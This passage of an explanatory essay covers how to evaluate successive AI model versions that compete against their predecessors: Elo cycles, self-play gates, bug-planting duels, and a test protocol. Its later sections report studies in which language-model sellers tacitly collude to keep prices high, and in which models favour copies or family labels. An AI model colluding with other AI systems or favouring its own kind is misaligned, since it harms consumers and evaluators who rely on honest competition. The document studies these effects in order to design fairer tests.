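|---|---|---|---|
| Each version against the one before | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Version 3 against 1, and 4 against 2 | 78% | 60% | 50% |
| Version 4 against version 1 | 86.5% | 55% | 35% |
| Real gain from version 1 to version 4 (Elo points) | 323 | 108 | 0 |

In the last column, the versions form a cycle of four, and each wins exactly half of its matches overall. Three rounds of development have produced no progress, although every new version clearly beat its predecessor. In the middle column, each version is stronger than the one before, but adding up the leads makes the improvement look three times as large as it is.

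The developer can tell these cases apart by playing the three missing pairings. Like a master tournament, these games measure only historical progress, meaning improvement against earlier versions, so the newest version also has to play opponents from outside its lineage.

Minn and colleagues made both comparisons with three versions of the language model GLM. On bugs planted by GLM-5.3, the newest version, GLM-5.1 failed in 7 of 14 attempts and GLM-5.2 in 4 of 14. GLM-5.3 failed in only 1 of 12 attempts on GLM-5.1's bugs and 1 of 13 on GLM-5.2's. The researchers then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from another company, on all three sets of bugs. It failed on 1 of GLM-5.1's 12 bugs, none of GLM-5.2's 13 and 6 of GLM-5.3's 14.

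The outside model's failures suggest that GLM-5.3 sets harder problems in general and has not just learned to exploit its relatives. If the three versions were equally good at planting bugs, at least six of the seven failures would fall on GLM-5.3's bugs only about once in 200 times. The same test shows no improvement from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, but it used so few bugs that it could easily have missed a difference.

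### Version gates in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Programs that learn by self-play keep producing new versions, so their developers have to decide when a new version should replace the old one. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, used a test called a *gate*. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest network played 400 games against the best one so far. If it won more than 55% of them, it became the new best network and generated the next training games.

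The margin was meant to prevent a network from being promoted by luck. A network exactly as strong as the current best has about a 2% chance of winning more than 55% of 400 games. But the margin also holds back small improvements, since a network that wins 52% of games in the long run passes only about one time in ten. The harm is limited because training continues from the latest network whether or not it passes, so small gains can accumulate until a later version passes.

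*Improved Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum* (2019) uses a more flexible gate. The match continues until a 95% confidence interval for the new version's win rate lies entirely above or below 50%, or is less than 10 percentage points wide. If the match ends because the interval is that narrow, the old version stays. Clear cases therefore need fewer games. According to the paper, the confidence level is only approximate, because repeated checks make a lucky win more likely.

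Neither gate can detect a cycle, because the new version plays only one opponent. All the successors in the four-version example would very probably pass the 55% gate, even in the column with no progress.

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, has no gate. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that is updated continually and always generates its own training games. AlphaZero beat a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days by 60 games to 40. This shows that a system can do well without a gate, but not that removing the gate helped, because the two programs also differed in other ways. If they were equally strong, AlphaZero would still win at least 60 of the 100 games about 3% of the time.

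### Ratings from self-play games

DeepMind (2017) reported Elo ratings that rose from about 3,100 for the 2015 version of AlphaGo to over 5,000 for AlphaGo Zero. The developers included AlphaGo's results against Fan Hui, a professional player, in the calculation. Without them, the ratings came out unrealistically high, which the developers attributed to self-play bias. The middle column of the table shows one way this can happen, since part of each version's lead over its predecessor comes from countering that predecessor.

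One later match agreed well with the ratings. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had learned partly from human games. That lead predicts a score of 87%, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games. However, the two programs had already played each other, at a faster pace, in the tournament that produced the ratings, so the match doesn't test whether adding up rating leads along a chain of versions predicts results between two that never met.

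Silver and colleagues calculated AlphaZero's ratings from a tournament among its successive versions and one outside program for each game, such as Stockfish for chess. They fixed the outside program's rating at its published value, which anchored the scale. But once a version wins nearly all its decisive games against that program, those games provide little information about how much better the next version is, and the ratings depend increasingly on games between AlphaZero versions.

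*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) replaces Elo during training with a simpler measure, a running total of the latest network's wins against a pool of its earlier versions. This uses more opponents than a gate does. In the purely cyclic example, the fourth version would win 65%, 50% and 35% of its matches against the three earlier ones. The average is 50%, so the lack of progress would be visible.

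### Training a model on its own matches

Records of matches between copies can also serve as training material. In *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent*, Zhang (2026) compared them with records from other models. Zhang had Qwen3 Coder 30B, a fairly small open model, play ten tournaments of CodeClash's snake game against itself, then trained it further on the reasoning and commands it had produced.

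Two other copies learned from about 1,000 rounds each, played by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the larger Qwen3 Coder Plus. A fourth learned from up to 430 rounds played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the winner of the original CodeClash tournaments. For this copy, Claude first rewrote its reasoning for each step to state what it had observed, what it was trying to achieve and what it did next. The table shows how many rounds the fine-tuned models won.

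| Source of the training material | Opponent | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own matches | Original model | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | Original model | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Original model | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewritten | Original model | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewritten | Qwen3 Coder Plus | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewritten | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

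The model's own matches seem to have helped it more than unedited records from other models. Zhang suggests that copying another model's behaviour directly can make a model less stable, and several of the fine-tuned models often broke their programs. A stronger teacher helped once its reasoning was explicit, but the benefit depended on which steps the training examples covered. A model trained on examples covering two or eight steps at a time, instead of the final six, lost 12 rounds to the original and won one.

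The evidence is weak. Zhang left out rounds with extreme results, such as 1,000 ties, most of which came from programs that did not run. These failures were common, so the table omits an important difference between the models. Even if the models were equally good, the fine-tuned one would score 8–2 or better about 5% of the time, and more often if results carry over from one round to the next, as they usually do in CodeClash.

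The problem with successors also affects the main comparison. The model that learned from its own matches played only closely related models, so its 8–2 win may mean that it is stronger or that it is good at beating the model it came from. The model that learned from Claude did about equally well against the original, but it also played two outside opponents. Those matches place it well above Qwen3 Coder Plus and far below Claude.

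Zhang's results contain an apparent cycle. The model trained on its own matches beat the original 8–2. The original won 6–3, with three ties, against another fine-tuned version, whose training favoured checking code after each change. That version beat the model trained on its own matches 3–1. Chance could easily explain a cycle based on so few rounds, but playing each model only against the original would not have revealed it.

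### Whether models recognise their own code

Tests against copies would be harder to interpret if models recognised each other and played differently as a result. Two copies in a zero-sum duel have nothing to gain by helping each other, but in a contest with more entrants they could gain from it, as Southampton's team did in the prisoner's dilemma.

Current models are poor at recognising their own code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five models solutions to programming problems, one at a time, and asked each model whether it had written the solution. Accuracy, averaged over a model's own code and other models' code, was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%.

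When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, they mostly chose the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, which writes shorter solutions, and 32% of the time against GPT-5, which writes longer ones. Claude Haiku also preferred its own solutions when judging quality, but this preference disappeared after the researchers removed comments and standardised the code's style.

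Earlier studies disagreed about whether models can recognize their own text. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) found that the results depend on the kind of text and how researchers ask the question, and that models tend to claim to have written text they consider better. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models did little better than chance when asked which of the ten had written a text.

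However, St. Amand and colleagues trained three models to recognise their own text, which also made the models more likely to prefer it. Even after Barkhordar and Thapa standardised the solutions, a simple classifier could identify the author of most of them. A model that cannot currently recognise its own code might therefore learn to do so if training rewarded it.

### Telling a model that its opponent is a copy

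Models react when told who they are playing. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar their opponent was. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity (70% of the time) and never at 100%.

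Telling a model that it is playing against a copy of itself can make it either less or more cooperative. In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), models repeatedly decided how many of 10 points to contribute to a shared fund, and some were falsely told that their opponent was a copy of themselves. When both players were instructed to put the common good first, GPT-4o contributed 2.3 fewer points per round if it was told this. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to be selfish and its opponent to serve the common good, Claude contributed 3.9 more points per round if it was told this. Most of these effects became much smaller when the instructions were reworded and no longer repeated every round.

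Labels showing which family a model belongs to can affect how models treat one another, even when the labels are wrong. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9 to 25 models to agree on a leader or on whom to exclude. When the models could see each member's family label, the groups split along those lines in all 24 experiments, even when the labels had been shuffled. They did not split in any of the 12 experiments without labels. These were cooperative games, so the effect in competitions may differ, but hiding the entrants' names is an easy precaution.

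### Whether copies collude

Copies can also end up cooperating without knowing that they are copies. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) simulated markets with four sellers, each run by a small language model that set its price every period. The models could not communicate, and nobody told them who the other sellers were. Acting together as a monopoly would earn the sellers more than ordinary competition, and Lee measured how much of this extra profit they obtained.

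Four copies of Claude obtained 79% of this extra profit, four copies of Gemini 72%, and four copies of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of GPT obtained none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixing the models made no significant difference to the level of collusion overall. Only markets with one seller from each company were significantly less collusive than the average market of copies.

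Two other studies found that sellers need not be identical to collude. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), groups of different models did not always collude less than groups of the same model. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a difference in model size can even help collusion, because the smaller model follows the larger one's price. A test that uses only copies would therefore show that a model tends to keep prices high, but a developer would need mixed markets to find out whether being among copies affects this tendency.

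### A predecessor's code in the training data

A successor may have learned from its predecessor's programs before the two play, because researchers often publish the code and records from their tournaments. Minn and colleagues report that OpenAI stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, after it found that leading models could reproduce the reference solutions.

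The same could happen with bots if a successor has learned its predecessor's published code. The successor could write a program that exploits that code's particular weaknesses, and win by a wide margin without being a better programmer.

SWE-Duel avoids this by having models write the problems during the test. A developer of bots could do something similar by having the predecessor write new bots after the successor's training data has been collected. Suppose the successor wins 80% of its matches against the published bots and 60% against the new ones. If both groups are equally hard for outside opponents to beat, the 20-point gap suggests that the successor benefited from having the published bots' code in its training data. The new bots may still resemble the published ones, so the gap could understate the benefit.

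### A test protocol

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the fourth version of a language model writes better bots than the first three. The following protocol deals with the problems above. Model names stay hidden throughout, and no bot changes after its author finishes it.

1. *Play all versions against each other.* This provides the pairings that are missing from a chain. If each of the four versions writes ten bots, there are 600 pairings between bots by different versions. All the old versions have to write their bots under the same conditions as the new one, with the same tools and the same number of attempts.
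2. *Add held-out outside opponents.* Only these can show that an improvement extends beyond the model's own family. They should come from several sources, such as human programmers and unrelated models, and ideally nobody should have published them before the test. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) combines both kinds of opponent on a large scale. Its 25 models played 38 games against each other and against fixed strategies.
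3. *Let a fresh attacker try to beat each version's bots.* A bot that does well against ordinary opponents can still be easy to exploit. The attacker should not belong to the same family, because it might share the bots' blind spots. The developer should give it the same budget against every version and state that budget, along with whether the attacker could read the code, because a failed attack rules out nothing beyond those limits.
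4. *Repeat the whole process, including the writing.* More matches between the same two bots reduce only the luck of the matches. Suppose the win rates of a version's bots vary with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average of ten bots then has a standard error of almost 5 points, however many matches each one plays.
5. *Report the cycles.* The developer should publish the full table of results and compare each pairing with what the ratings predict. Among four equally strong versions, chance alone would produce one cycle of three on average, so a single cycle means little unless its win rates are clearly different from 50%.

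The fourth part also applies to tests by copies. Minn and colleagues rechecked 44 SWE-Duel bugs by having the model that planted each bug try to fix it three more times. The models fixed 35 of the bugs on all three attempts but failed at least once on each of the other nine, although every bug had already been fixed once by the model that planted it.

The GLM comparison nearly follows the first two parts of this protocol, though with only one outside model and few bugs. Neither it nor the original AlphaZero paper included a separate attacker. The attack on KataGo shows how much testing with an attacker can reveal about a strong program.

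A developer who cannot run the full evaluation should probably reduce precision before omitting a whole part. Halving the number of matches makes every estimate somewhat less certain, but omitting the outside opponents or the attacker leaves a question that no number of matches between the versions can answer.

### Is relative strength all that counts?

One may object that this protocol is too demanding, since all that counts in a competition is beating the opponents who are there. Fu and colleagues make a similar point about their own tournaments, where a program's performance depends entirely on its opponents. If a company has one rival and its new bot beats that rival 65% of the time, it may not matter whether the bot is stronger in general or only a good counter to that rival.

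The objection is right when the opponents are known and cannot change. A developer who enters a bot in a single tournament with a published list of fixed opponents should write the bot that does best against that list. Testing it against other opponents would only distract from that goal. The developer can also give more weight to the opponents the bot is more likely to meet.

But the field of rivals usually changes. Competitors revise their programs, new ones enter, and an old strategy may return once nobody is prepared for it. In the four-version example, the fourth version beats the third 65% of the time, whether it improved by getting stronger or by countering the third. Suppose half of its rivals then go back to playing like the first version. The fourth version now wins about 76% of its matches if the improvement was all strength, but only 50% if it was all countering.

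Results against outsiders and a fresh attacker therefore matter more for a bot that must stay in use for a year than for one its developer can replace every day. Relative strength also matters less to someone using the matches to judge a model's capability, since a model can beat its predecessor without becoming a better programmer.
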